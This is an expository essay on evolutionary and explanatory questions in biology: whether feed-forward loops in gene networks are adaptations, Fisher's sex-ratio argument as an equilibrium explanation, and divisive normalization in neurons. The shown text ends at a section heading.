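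In *E. coli*, the genes for the flagella, which the cell uses to swim, are controlled by a loop that works more like an OR gate. *Network motifs in biological networks*, by Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, lists the regulator FlhDC as X, the regulator FliA as Y, and five sets of flagellar genes as Z. In 2005 Shiraz Kalir, Mangan and Alon found that the two regulators' effects on the motor genes roughly add together. The genes switched on promptly but stayed active for on the order of an hour after FlhDC had gone, so a brief loss of the signal would not stop the cell from building a flagellum.

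The arabinose and lactose systems differ in more than their wiring, which is a drawback when comparing them. Mitrophanov, Jewett and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution and Dynamics of Regulatory Architectures Controlling Polymyxin B Resistance*, avoided this problem by building different circuits into otherwise identical strains of *Salmonella*. The circuits controlled an antibiotic resistance gene that responds to low magnesium. In one strain the regulator PhoP acted on the gene directly, while in another it also acted through PmrD, a protein that keeps a second regulator active. The second strain had a feed-forward loop with an OR gate, although one step of its indirect path changes a protein's activity instead of a gene's transcription.

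When the researchers lowered the magnesium, both strains responded quickly. When they raised it again, the gene stayed active much longer in the strain with the loop, as predicted. But Mitrophanov and colleagues also simulated an ordinary feed-forward loop, in which every step acts through gene transcription, with many different rates. It rarely produced a long delay at switch-off, and with most of the rates it did not act as a sign-sensitive delay. So the wiring can produce the delay, but only with suitable rates.

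### When waiting pays

A delay is only useful if it saves the cell more than it costs. In 2005 Erez Dekel, Mangan and Alon worked out which environments would favour the loop by comparing the costs and benefits of making Z. In a simple version of their model, production costs the cell c per minute while the signal lasts, and Z brings in up to b per minute, in proportion to how much of it has accumulated. After t minutes of production, the net effect on growth is

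G(t) = −ct + b[t − (1 − e^(−at))/a]

Making a protein burdens the cell before enough has accumulated to be useful, so short bursts of production do more harm than good. If the burden is c = 1 per minute, the benefit at the full protein level is b = 2 per minute, and the protein's half-life is 30 minutes, a 20-minute burst gives a net loss of 12 and a three-hour burst gives a net gain of 95. The break-even point is about 69 minutes.

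| Length of pulse | Effect without the loop | Effect with a 30-minute delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | −12 | 0 |
| 180 minutes | +95 | +66 |

The loop saves 12 on every short pulse and loses 29 on every long one. It therefore gives a net benefit if there are at least 2.4 short pulses for each long one, or somewhat more once the resources used to make Y are included.

A mixture of short and long pulses favours the loop only if a pulse's age helps predict how much longer it will last. Suppose that pulse lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which a signal is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. A pulse that has survived the 30-minute delay has, on average, as much time left as a new pulse. The loop's average gain is therefore the gain without the loop multiplied by the fraction of pulses that outlast the delay. If responding is worthwhile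 on average, waiting only reduces the gain, and if it isn't, the cell does best never to respond.

Dekel, Mangan and Alon concluded that selection would favour the loop where pulse lengths vary enough to include both damaging short pulses and long ones. This result is useful because it gives conditions under which the loop should be absent. Testing it on *E. coli* would require knowing how long sugar shortages and other signals lasted for the bacterium's ancestors, which is much harder to measure than a 20-minute delay.

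### Loops as by-products

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized colleagues who assumed that every trait was an adaptation. Their main example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where domes rest on rounded arches. Putting a dome on round arches always creates tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called *spandrels*. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many biological traits may likewise be by-products of how an organism is built, even if they later became useful.

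Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde applied the idea to network motifs in 2006, and Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that mutation and random drift could build complicated gene networks without selection for the networks' structure. Gene duplication is the simplest way this could happen. Suppose X controls Y, and both control Z. If a copying error duplicates Z and its control region, the copy also responds to X and Y, and the network gains a second feed-forward loop. Selection may keep the new gene because its protein is useful, even if the loop's delay makes no difference to fitness.

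The arrangement of the loops in *E. coli* is at least compatible with this. Kashtan and colleagues list 42 loops, but only 10 different genes serve as X and 19 as Y. CRP is X in 16 of the loops. The loops are therefore far from 42 independent inventions, even if selection favoured some of them. But shared regulators don't prove duplication. The four sets of arabinose genes in the table do related jobs, and selection could equally well have put them under the same control because the cell needs them at the same time.

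In 2006, Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg simulated how genomes change through duplication, deletion and mutation. They concluded that feed-forward loops can become over-represented as a side effect of these processes. Evidence from real genomes is more mixed. Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, studied yeasts whose ancestor duplicated its entire genome around 100 million years ago. They found signs that duplication of transcription factors had produced motifs, but also that genes had gained new connections under selection.

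Some types of feed-forward loop may be common partly because evolution can easily find or adjust a function for them, which is different from performing one particular function best. In *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, Widder, Solé and Macía (2012) calculated how likely each type is to perform each of the functions open to it. The shape of this distribution correlated well with how common the types are in nature.

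If selection maintained the loops for their function, one might expect them to be better conserved than other patterns. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, compared motifs across yeast species and found that over-abundance had no immediate functional or evolutionary counterpart. Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007), in *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, found three-node patterns that specific conditions seem to favour, but these consisted mostly of recently evolved genes.

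These results are evidence against the idea that a common pattern must be old and indispensable, but they are weaker evidence against selection in general. A loop that filters out false signals in one environment may be useless in another, so species could gain and lose individual loops even if each was useful while it lasted. The studies also concern yeast, and bacteria may differ.

### Does the wiring determine the behaviour?

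Another objection is that a wiring pattern can't have been selected for its function if it has no particular function. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, modelled the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes. Their model used about 30 equations to describe protein binding and the production of RNA and protein. They tested five variants, based on bi-fans in yeast, under steady and pulsed inputs and found no characteristic behaviour. One variant acted as an AND gate, and another with the same wiring and the same signs acted as an OR gate.

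In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2015) checked every possible three-gene circuit in a simple model where each gene is either on or off. The 16,777,216 circuits use 104 wiring patterns. Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state the genes reach from it. Both the feed-forward loop and three genes with no connections could perform all 64 possible functions.

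That second fact suggests a problem with the definition. In this model nothing regulates X in a feed-forward loop, so X's own rule leaves it permanently on or permanently off after the first step, and the other two genes soon settle. The model has no signal that comes and goes, and the definition doesn't account for how long the genes take to settle, although the loop's proposed function depends on timing. The result confirms that wiring without gates doesn't fix a function, but it provides little evidence about whether an AND-gated loop with suitable rates filters short pulses.

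Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, used the same on-off model but asked a more general question about the circuits' behaviour. Three genes have eight possible states, and each state leads to another until the circuit either stops or repeats a cycle. The states that end up in the same place form a *basin*. Ahnert and Fink measured how fragmented a circuit's behaviour is by its basin entropy:

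S = −Σ s_i ln s_i

where s_i is basin i's share of all the states. If all eight states lead to the same end, S is 0. One version of the three-node feedback loop has two basins of one state and two of three states, which gives S = 1.26.

The structure of a pattern evidently does constrain what it can do. All versions of the feed-forward loop have a single basin and end in a fixed state, so their average entropy is 0. The feedback loop's average is 0.364, and it can produce cycles of four different lengths. Ahnert and Fink then compared the entropy and number of cycle lengths of the 13 connected three-node patterns with the patterns' over-representation in four biological networks, including the worm's nervous system. From one pattern to the next, changes in over-representation had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in entropy and −0.82 with changes in the number of cycle lengths.

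But these measures mainly separate patterns with feedback from patterns without it, and simple chains also have an entropy of 0. The correlations may therefore help explain why feedback loops are rare, but they do much less to explain why a cell would have a feed-forward loop instead of a chain. Stivala and Lomi's models showed that even the rarity of feedback loops may need no functional explanation.

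Different wiring can also do the same job. Buzi and Khammash (2016), in *Implementation Considerations, Not Topological Differences, Are the Main Determinants of Noise Suppression*, found that incoherent feed-forward circuits and feedback circuits suppress fixed differences between cells equally well. Both were poor at suppressing the randomness of the chemical reactions, reducing the variance by 25% at best.

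### Evolving the loop on a computer

Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019) tested the adaptive account most directly, in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*. They argued that a shuffled network is a poor null model because a good one would have to reproduce every non-adaptive influence on the real network, including the patterns of mutation. They instead simulated evolution with and without selection for filtering.

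Xiong and colleagues simulated cells in which transcription factors control genes by binding to matching eight-letter stretches of regulatory DNA. Proteins take time to make, and gene activity fluctuates at random. Mutations change the DNA sequences, the rates and the strength of binding, and can duplicate or delete genes. They took most of the parameter ranges from yeast.

Weak connections appear in this model without any selection. The probability that a random stretch of eight letters has exactly two mismatches with a given binding site is 0.0038. A control region of 150 letters has 137 possible positions in each of two directions, so on average it contains about one such weak site for any given transcription factor. A researcher who counted every weak site as a connection would find many loops that do nothing.

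Each cell faced two environments. In one, the signal persisted and making the output protein was beneficial. In the other, the signal lasted only 10 minutes and making the protein was harmful. The signal played the role of X and could act directly on the output gene, so only a suitable Y and an AND gate had to evolve. Xiong and colleagues describe this as the easiest case they could devise.

AND-gated loops evolved often in the runs that reached high fitness, but not in those that got stuck at low fitness. When the researchers added a binding site that broke the AND gate, the cells responded slightly better to real signals but much worse to false ones, and their overall fitness fell. AND-gated loops were much rarer in control runs that had no selection, no false signals, or false signals to which responding did little harm. Most loops in the controls lacked an AND gate, and most were no longer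 counted once the researchers excluded weak binding sites. Under selection for filtering out false signals, AND-gated loops still evolved when making protein did not itself reduce fitness, so the harm done by a false response was enough to favour them.

This is good evidence that selection for filtering can produce the loop and that the mutations in this model rarely produce the AND-gated version without that selection. It also shows that the usual counts of loops leave out something important, because they record which genes regulate which but not the gate, and in the simulation the gate distinguished selected loops from accidental ones. Gene duplication could therefore explain a general surplus of feed-forward wiring, while selection explains a surplus of AND-gated loops. Xiong and colleagues note that earlier work on duplication had shown only the general surplus.

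Xiong and colleagues' next experiment complicates the adaptive account. They prevented the signal from acting directly on the output gene, as is often the case in real cells. Many runs now evolved a *diamond*, in which the signal activates two transcription factors and both must be present to activate the output. Milo and colleagues called this wiring a bi-parallel. Of the 30 fittest runs, 26 evolved an AND-gated diamond and 18 evolved an AND-gated feed-forward loop; some evolved both.

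The two paths in a diamond have the same number of steps, but one transcription factor breaks down faster and so reaches its steady level sooner. The output gene therefore receives a fast and a slow version of the signal. Glass, Jin and Riedel-Kruse (2021), in *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs*, show more generally that a chain of steps can behave almost like a single step with a delay. A cell can therefore create a slow path by adding a step or by slowing down an existing one.

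When there were no false signals from outside the cell, diamonds still evolved but AND-gated feed-forward loops did not. Diamonds apparently evolved because they protect against random fluctuations inside the cell. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the loop delays the output for longer than is needed to filter out such brief fluctuations. Another possible reason is that a false response in a diamond requires two transcription factors to appear independently by chance, whereas in a loop one that appears by chance can switch on the other.

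Diamonds are not over-represented in the gene networks of bacteria or yeast, as they should be if only filtering mattered. Xiong and colleagues reply that their model treats the outside signal as a transcription factor, which real signals are not. With the signal removed, the diamonds would no longer be recognisable, while some of the evolved circuits would still contain a feed-forward loop. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the predicted count depend on whether researchers include the signal in the network.

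The simulation also can't establish what happened to *E. coli*. It shows what would follow if false signals were common and harmful, but we don't know whether they were, and the same uncertainty limits the cost-benefit model. Comparing real systems could help. If selection favoured the loop for filtering, AND gates should be more common where brief false signals are frequent, whereas duplication alone gives no reason to expect that.

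### Design without adaptation

The philosophers Sara Green, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that biologists can explain how a circuit works without first settling whether selection favoured it, a position they call design sans adaptation. A *design principle*, in this sense, describes how an arrangement of parts produces a capacity. Biologists can use engineers' methods, including calculations of what would be optimal, to help find such principles without implying that natural selection produced the arrangement.

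The *Salmonella* experiment is a fairly clean test of this because Mitrophanov and colleagues built the strain with the loop themselves, so natural selection had not shaped that circuit in that bacterium. The design principle still explains why the strain's resistance gene switches off slowly, and the explanation needs no evolutionary history. The principle also predicts that changing the threshold or speeding up the breakdown of the intermediate protein would change the delay.

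The argument is weaker as an account of what a loop is for. An AND-gated loop delays its response when a signal starts, stops promptly when the signal ends, and uses extra protein, and the design principle applies equally to all these effects. To single out filtering as the loop's function, a biologist has to show either that past selection favoured it or that it benefits the cell now. A cost-benefit calculation can support the claim of current benefit without a claim about the past, provided that someone measures the signals the cell receives.

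A design principle also can't explain why the loop is so common. The formula for T applies whether *E. coli* has 42 loops or one. An explanation of the number must identify a process that creates or preserves loops, such as gene duplication or selection, and show that it operated in bacteria.

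## The equal sex ratio: explaining an outcome without its history

Biologists can't recover the signals that the ancestors of *E. coli* encountered, so it's hard to say why its feed-forward loops evolved. They know just as little about the ancestral sex ratios of most animals, but the standard explanation of why so many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females doesn't need that history.

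The biologist Ronald Fisher published this explanation in 1930, but it was not entirely new. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober traces an early version to Charles Darwin, who dropped it from the second edition of his book, and an algebraic version to Carl Düsing in 1884.

### Why the rarer sex pays

Take a generation of 25 males and 75 females who together have 150 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has 150/25 = 6 offspring and the average female has 150/75 = 2. Now compare mothers in the previous generation who each had four children:

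| Sons | Daughters | Grandchildren with 25 males, 75 females | Grandchildren with 50 males, 50 females |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 24 | 12 |

If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it will spread while males are rare. The advantage of having sons shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equal in number, because sons and daughters then each produce three grandchildren on average. With 90 males and 10 females, the average female would have nine times as many offspring as the average male, so having daughters would be the advantage instead.

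This argument doesn't require monogamy. A few males may father most of the offspring while others father none, but the average per male is still the number of offspring divided by the number of males. Darwin's version did depend on monogamy, because he reasoned that surplus males would fail to find a partner.

Fisher's own addition was to count what parents spend instead of how many offspring they have. Suppose a generation of *m* males and *f* females has *N* offspring, and that raising a son costs *c*ₘ and raising a daughter costs *c*_f. One unit of resources spent on sons brings a parent *N*/(*m* *c*ₘ) grandchildren, and one unit spent on daughters brings *N*/(*f* *c*_f). Parents can't gain by shifting resources from one sex to the other when these are equal, which means

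*m* *c*ₘ = *f* *c*_f

The stable state is therefore equal total parental investment in the two sexes. Equal numbers follow only if sons and daughters require the same investment. If a daughter requires twice as much as a son, the population should settle at two males for every female. Deaths after the young become independent do not affect this, because the parents have finished investing by then.

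### Many starting points, one outcome

In *Equilibrium explanation*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1983) used Fisher's argument as his main example of this kind of explanation. An ordinary causal explanation traces how an outcome came about, while an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have come about along any of a wide range of paths. If someone discovered that a species with equal numbers of males and females had once been 70% female, that might help to explain how long the change took, but it would add nothing to Fisher's reason for the equal ratio.

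The argument explains the sex ratio in the population but does not determine the ratio in each family. When the sexes are equally common, a mother does equally well with any mix of sons and daughters, as the last column of the table shows. A population in which half the mothers had only sons and half had only daughters would therefore also be in equilibrium. The population returns to equality after a disturbance because the disturbance makes one sex rarer, which gives an advantage to mothers who produce more of that sex.

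### Stable is not the same as best

In some cases the equilibrium is also the best available outcome. One example, from *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice 2013), is Geoffrey Parker's study of dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilizes more of the female's eggs, with diminishing returns, but has less time to look for other females. Searching for a female and guarding her afterwards took 156 minutes on average. Parker calculated that mating for 41 minutes would give the most fertilized eggs per minute over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. The flies averaged 36 minutes. In this model a male's best mating time doesn't depend on what other males do, so selection should push the population towards the optimum.

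A parent's best mix of sons and daughters depends on what other parents do, so the equilibrium sex ratio can differ from the one that is best for the population. In a population of 100 adults, where each female can have 10 offspring and each male can fertilize at least nine females, 90 females would produce 900 offspring, while 50 would produce only 500. But when 90 of the adults are female, a son brings his parents nine times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, so families that produce more sons spread and the population's output falls. The equal ratio is stable because no parent can gain by departing from it, even though the population would grow faster with fewer males.

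In 1966 George Williams tried to use sex ratios to test whether traits evolve for the good of the group. Selection among groups should produce an excess of females when a group has room to grow, whereas selection among individuals should produce Fisher's ratio. Williams reported ratios close to one in all well-studied sexual animals and counted this as strong evidence against group selection. Sober points out that the report was wrong even given what was known at the time, since many insects have far more females than males.

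### When the ratio should not be equal

William Hamilton showed in 1967 that Fisher's result depends on males competing for mates across a large population. He considered parasitic wasps whose young hatch inside a host and mate with each other there before the fertilized females fly off to find new hosts. Brothers then compete with each other for the same few females, which biologists call *local mate competition*.

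Suppose *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one host, and a share *s* of the young are male. Consider what happens if one mother replaces a daughter with a son:

- She loses that daughter's brood. She also loses the chance, 1 in *n*, that one of her own sons would have fathered it. The total loss is 1 + 1/*n* broods.
- The new son fathers (1 − *s*)/*s* broods on average, since that is the number of females per male. But he takes 1/*n* of these from his own brothers, so the gain is (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *s*)/*s*.

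Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the stable share of males:

*s* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*

With two mothers this is 1/4, and with ten it is 9/20. As *n* grows, it approaches Fisher's one half. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

An example from Sober shows how selection works when two mothers share a host. An "Even" mother has five sons and five daughters, a "Biased" mother has one son and nine daughters, and each daughter has 10 offspring. Two Even mothers together have 100 grandchildren, a mixed pair has 140, and two Biased mothers have 180. If each grandchild counts half towards the grandmother on its father's side and half towards the one on its mother's side, the totals per mother are:

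| | Shares with an Even mother | Shares with a Biased mother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even mother | 50 | 83 |
| Biased mother | 57 | 90 |

In a mixed pair the Even mother does better than her partner, by 83 to 57, which is why Sober calls the Biased trait altruistic. But the Biased type spreads, because a Biased mother always does better than an Even mother would with the same partner. Selection stops reducing the share of sons at 25%, the stable share for two mothers. At that share a pair would have 150 grandchildren, fewer than the 180 that two Biased mothers have.

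Wasps are good for testing the formula because a mother can control the sex of her young. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. In 1991 Steven Orzack and colleagues studied strains of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* from one natural population, placing females on hosts in groups of up to 12. In some strains females produced a larger share of sons in larger groups, as Hamilton's argument predicts, but in others they did not. The strains also differed in how closely they fitted the predicted values. Given these differences, it would be wrong to say that the species as a whole behaves optimally.

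That mixed result is less damaging if the prediction is about tendencies. Sober compares the prediction to the claim that smoking causes cancer, which doesn't imply that every smoker gets cancer. Mating among siblings should make an excess of females more likely than in otherwise similar populations where mating is random.

### Is this a causal explanation?

Many philosophers hold that explaining an event means identifying its causes. Fisher's argument is hard to fit to this view because it leaves out the population's actual history. Sober took equilibrium explanations to be non-causal for this reason, and Rice extends the claim to many optimality models.

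Michael Strevens, who defends a causal theory, replies with the example of a ball released at the edge of a basin. Someone who explains why it ended up at the bottom needn't trace its path, but does say that it started somewhere on the edge and followed one of the paths leading down. That is still a little information about the actual causes. Rice objects that if this information were what made the explanation work, more of it should make the explanation better. Strevens accepts something close to this, since he thinks models that leave out the underlying mechanisms give only partial explanations. But a detailed history of one species wouldn't help explain why so many species have the same ratio. It would also leave out the fact that other histories would have led to that ratio.

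Rice's reply works well for the general pattern but less well for a single population, where someone may reasonably want to know what happened in it. Rice agrees that the choice between generality and detail depends on what we want to explain.

Angela Potochnik defends a broader causal view in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*. Her example is a cup of coffee that is at the temperature of her office because it has been sitting there for hours. This explanation leaves out how hot the coffee was at first but includes what fixed its final temperature and what allowed the coffee to reach it. She argues that a general causal theory should have room for such explanations. That seems right for the coffee, since the temperature of a room is a cause on almost any view.

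Rice also argues that the trade-offs themselves aren't causes. On a popular account, a cause is something one could in principle change separately from the rest of the system. A dung fly can't search while it is mating, and it is hard to see how anyone could intervene to change that, so this trade-off wouldn't count as a cause. But the argument doesn't cover every constraint. An experimenter could keep some wasps in pairs and others in groups of ten for many generations, and Hamilton's formula predicts that they would evolve different sex ratios, so the number of mothers looks very much like a cause.

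In 2014 Robert Batterman and Rice proposed a different account of how such models explain, which they called *minimal-model explanation*. A minimal model omits or misrepresents nearly all the details of the systems it applies to. Idealized versions of Fisher's model, for example, assume an infinite population whose members pass on their traits asexually, which is true of no species the model explains. According to Batterman and Rice, such a model explains because a separate argument shows that it belongs to the same *universality class* as the real systems, not because it accurately represents a few important causes. A universality class is a set of systems that behave alike in the relevant respect although their details differ. The argument has to establish why those details don't matter.

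They are right that a list of features shared by the model and the species doesn't explain why everything else can be ignored. But to decide whether a particular wasp belongs in Fisher's class, a biologist has to find out how it mates, how many resources it puts into each son and daughter, and whether its sex ratio is heritable. Those are shared features, and most of them are causes, so the account probably can't do without them.

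### Evolving bacteria towards a predicted optimum

An equilibrium explanation implies that a population will shift to a new equilibrium when its constraints change. Erez Dekel and Uri Alon tested a prediction of this kind in *E. coli*, which uses a group of genes called the *lac operon* to live on the sugar lactose. One of the proteins these genes encode brings lactose into the cell, and another splits it into simpler sugars. Making these proteins uses up resources, so the best amount to make should depend on how much lactose is available.

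Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, first measured separately how much making the protein slows growth and how much using it speeds growth. To measure the slowdown, they grew the bacteria on another food, without lactose, and switched on the genes with a chemical that the cells can't eat. Full production slowed growth by a little over 4%. They then kept the genes fully switched on and added lactose, which at high concentrations turned this slowdown into a gain of about 10%. From the difference between the two effects, they predicted the best protein level for each lactose concentration.

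Next they let populations evolve at different concentrations. Each day they diluted the cells 100-fold into fresh medium, and the cells took log₂100, or about 6.6, generations to grow back. The experiment ran for about 500 generations, and the cells reached the predicted levels within a few hundred.

The shape of the cost curve affects how impressive the match is. Suppose the benefit is 8*Z* percent, where *Z* is the amount of protein and *Z* = 1 is normal full production. Costs of 4*Z*² percent and 4*Z* percent are both 4% at full production, but they lead to different predictions. If the cost is 4*Z*² percent, the net benefit 8*Z* − 4*Z*² is greatest at *Z* = 1, and halving the benefit moves the best level to *Z* = 0.5. If the cost is 4*Z* percent, the net benefit is 4*Z*, so more protein is always better.

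Gore's main criticism of the experiment, in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Microbial Evolution Experiments and Optimal Gene Circuit Design*, is that the measured costs only weakly supported a curve over a straight line. Later measurements by other researchers found something close to a straight line. Dekel and Alon also considered two curved cost functions that their measurements could not distinguish but that gave very different predictions at high lactose. Only the one based on a limited supply of resources matched the evolved cells. At those concentrations, the evolved populations were therefore used to choose the cost function as much as to test it.

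An optimum could still exist with a straight cost line if the benefits level off, as Gore suspects they do, because a cell can only use so much sugar. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* (2011) describes a later experiment that supports an optimum more directly. Researchers combined a chemical that switches on the genes but isn't food with a food that doesn't switch them on. They could then set the protein level independently of the food supply and find the level at which growth was fastest, without assuming the shape of either curve.

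### What an equilibrium explanation needs

These cases suggest four conditions for a good equilibrium explanation. One is a defined set of alternatives, because an outcome can only be stable or best compared with something else. Fisher compared every possible division of resources between sons and daughters. Dekel and Alon compared different amounts of the same proteins. The bacteria might also have evolved a more efficient enzyme, which could have moved the optimum, but Dekel and Alon checked for this and found no increase in activity per unit of enzyme.

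Some process must also move the system towards the equilibrium. For the sex ratio, this is selection acting on heritable differences between parents, which may be scarce in mammals. About half of a male mammal's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, so cell division already produces roughly equal numbers of males and females. The equal ratio in mammals may therefore owe more to this mechanism than to Fisher's process, although his argument could still help to explain why selection hasn't favoured a different mechanism.

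An outcome can be explained without its history only if the process leads to the same state from a wide range of starting points. In Fisher's model, a population can start with almost any sex ratio and still reach an equal one. The lac experiment provides less evidence on this because its populations all began from the same strain. A stronger test would be to start with strains that make far too much or far too little of the proteins and see whether they reach the same level in the same medium.

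Finally, researchers need evidence for the constraints that is independent of the outcome they want to explain. Parker timed how long his flies spent searching and guarding, and anyone testing Hamilton's formula can count the mothers on a host. Without such evidence, Fisher's equation can fit any ratio. If a population is 60% male, a biologist could conclude that each daughter must require one and a half times as much parental investment as each son.

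## Divisive normalization: one computation, many mechanisms

Fisher's sex-ratio argument applies to both mammals and wasps, although they determine the sex of their young by different mechanisms. Neuroscientists have similarly claimed that different mechanisms can carry out divisive normalization. The retina, the visual cortex and the fly's olfactory system all seem to scale down each neuron's response according to the activity of a pool of neurons, but they use different cellular machinery to do it.

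### The equation

David Heeger developed the modern form of the model in the early 1990s for the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Neurons in V1 respond to edges and stripes at a preferred orientation. Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, describe two facts that earlier, mostly linear models of these neurons could not explain. Responses level off as contrast rises, and a pattern that does not excite a neuron can still suppress its response to one that does. A simple version of Heeger's equation accounts for both:

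R = Dⁿ / (sⁿ + Σ Dₖⁿ)

Here R is the neuron's response as a fraction of its maximum, and D is its driving input, which is high when the stimulus matches the neuron's preference. Dₖ is the driving input to neuron *k* in the *normalization pool*, and Σ sums over the whole pool, which usually includes the neuron itself. The constant s sets how much drive is needed for a strong response and prevents division by zero. The exponent n is about 2 on average in V1.

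With n = 2 and s = 10, a striped pattern that gives the neuron a drive of 10 and excites no other neuron in the pool produces a response of 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Adding a mask, a second set of stripes at right angles to the first, reduces the response to 100/2,700, or about 0.04. The mask doesn't drive this neuron, but it gives another neuron in the pool a drive of 50, which adds 2,500 to the denominator.

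| Drive D | Response without the mask | Response with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The middle column shows *saturation*. Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 adds 0.30 to the response, while doubling it from 40 to 80 adds only 0.04. The last column shows *cross-orientation suppression*. The mask has the same effect as raising s from 10 to about 51 (√(10² + 50²)), so the neuron needs roughly five times as much drive to give the same response.

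Recordings from V1 match pooled normalization rather than the simpler explanation that each neuron saturates at its own maximum firing rate. Neurons level off at the same contrast whatever the orientation, even when they are firing far below their maximum. The two explanations differ for a neuron that the stimulus doesn't suit. Suppose the pool contains neuron A, whose drive equals the contrast, and neuron B, whose drive is half of that. With normalization, A's response is four times B's at every contrast, and at very high contrast A levels off at 0.8 and B at 0.2. If each neuron instead approached its own maximum, B would eventually respond almost as strongly as A, and the population would no longer signal which orientation was present.

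The equation also predicts that a stimulus that excites a neuron when shown alone can reduce the neuron's response to another stimulus. For example, suppose n = 1 and s = 10, the neuron's drive is the contrast of pattern 1 plus a fifth of the contrast of pattern 2, and the pool is the sum of both contrasts. With each pattern at a contrast of 50, the response is 0.83 to pattern 1 alone, 0.17 to pattern 2 alone, and 0.55 to both together. Researchers have found this switch from excitation to suppression in V1.

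### Evidence across brain areas and species

In 2012 Heeger and Matteo Carandini reviewed such findings and proposed that normalization is a canonical neural computation. Much of their evidence is that the same shift in sensitivity occurs in systems that have little else in common.

In the fruit fly, each smell receptor neuron carries one type of receptor and sends signals to a region called the antennal lobe. Olsen and colleagues found in 2010 that a mask odour, which doesn't drive a given antennal-lobe neuron, still reduces that neuron's response to a test odour that does. The more mask odour they added, the more test odour the neuron needed to respond as strongly, much as in the table. In the light-sensitive cells of a turtle's retina, background light acts as the mask, and the equation fits with n = 1.

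The equation also describes responses to reward. Neurons in one part of a macaque's parietal cortex respond more strongly when an eye movement to a particular target will earn more juice. Their responses fall when the other available targets become more valuable, even if the first target's reward stays the same. The equation fitted these responses better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including one in which neurons encode each target's absolute value.

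To account for attention, the model needs one more factor, which multiplies the drive of attended stimuli before the division. This helped explain why some experiments found that attention mattered mainly for low-contrast stimuli, while others found that it raised responses at every contrast. Suppose attention multiplies the drive by 1.5, with n = 2 and s = 10. If the pool contains only attended stimuli, attention raises the response from 0.20 to 0.36 at a drive of 5 but barely changes it at a drive of 80, because the denominator grows too. If nine-tenths of the pool's activity comes from unattended stimuli, the response roughly doubles in both cases. The effect of attention should therefore depend on the size of the stimulus and how widely the subject attends, and a later behavioural study that varied both confirmed this.

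The model may also reconcile two rules for how a neuron responds to two objects at once. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites several monkey studies that found a weighted average of the responses to each object, and another that often found a joint response matching the stronger of the two. In the example with two patterns, the joint response of 0.55 is close to the average of 0.83 and 0.17. If the contrast of pattern 2 drops to 5, the joint response rises to 0.78, close to the response to pattern 1 alone.

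In *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) found that individual mouse neurons differ a good deal in how strongly they normalize, with a spread similar to that in cats and macaques.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Neurons can approximate division in several ways. One is *shunting inhibition*, in which open channels let current leak out of the cell. By Ohm's law, the change in voltage is V = I/g, where I is the incoming current and g is the membrane's conductance, or how easily current flows across it. Doubling g halves the response. It also halves the membrane's time constant, C/g, where C is its capacitance, so the response should become faster as well as weaker. Experimenters can therefore test for shunting by measuring response timing.

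| Mechanism | How it reduces responses | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presynaptic inhibition | Other neurons reduce the signal that an input releases | In the fly, a drug that blocks inhibition greatly reduced the effect of a mask odour |
| Shunting inhibition | Current leaks out of the cell | Between the retina and V1, higher contrast makes responses both weaker and faster; in V1, conductance rises with contrast but also depends on orientation, which a general pool signal shouldn't |
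| Synaptic depression | A connection weakens as it is used | It could explain suppression by a mask that uses the same connections, but not by stimuli that reach the neuron through other ones |
| Balanced amplification | A circuit of excitatory and inhibitory cells amplifies strong inputs less than weak ones | *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* cites experiments that favour amplification through such recurrent circuits |

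In mammals, however, saturation and cross-orientation suppression did not change when researchers used a drug to block the main type of fast inhibitory receptor in V1. The fly's mechanism therefore can't simply be the general one.

Even within V1, different kinds of suppression seem to have different sources. A mask that overlaps the test pattern suppresses the neuron almost at once and at nearly any orientation, which points to signals on their way into the cortex, since these have similar properties. Stripes surrounding the test pattern suppress the neuron more slowly, and more strongly when their orientation matches, so this suppression probably comes from neurons that have already processed the image. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* attributes part of the pool's reach to signals returning from other cortical areas. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms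 underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* found clear differences between layers in the scale, tuning and timing of normalization, and criticizes the common assumption that one normalization process serves all the neurons in an area.

### Why divide?

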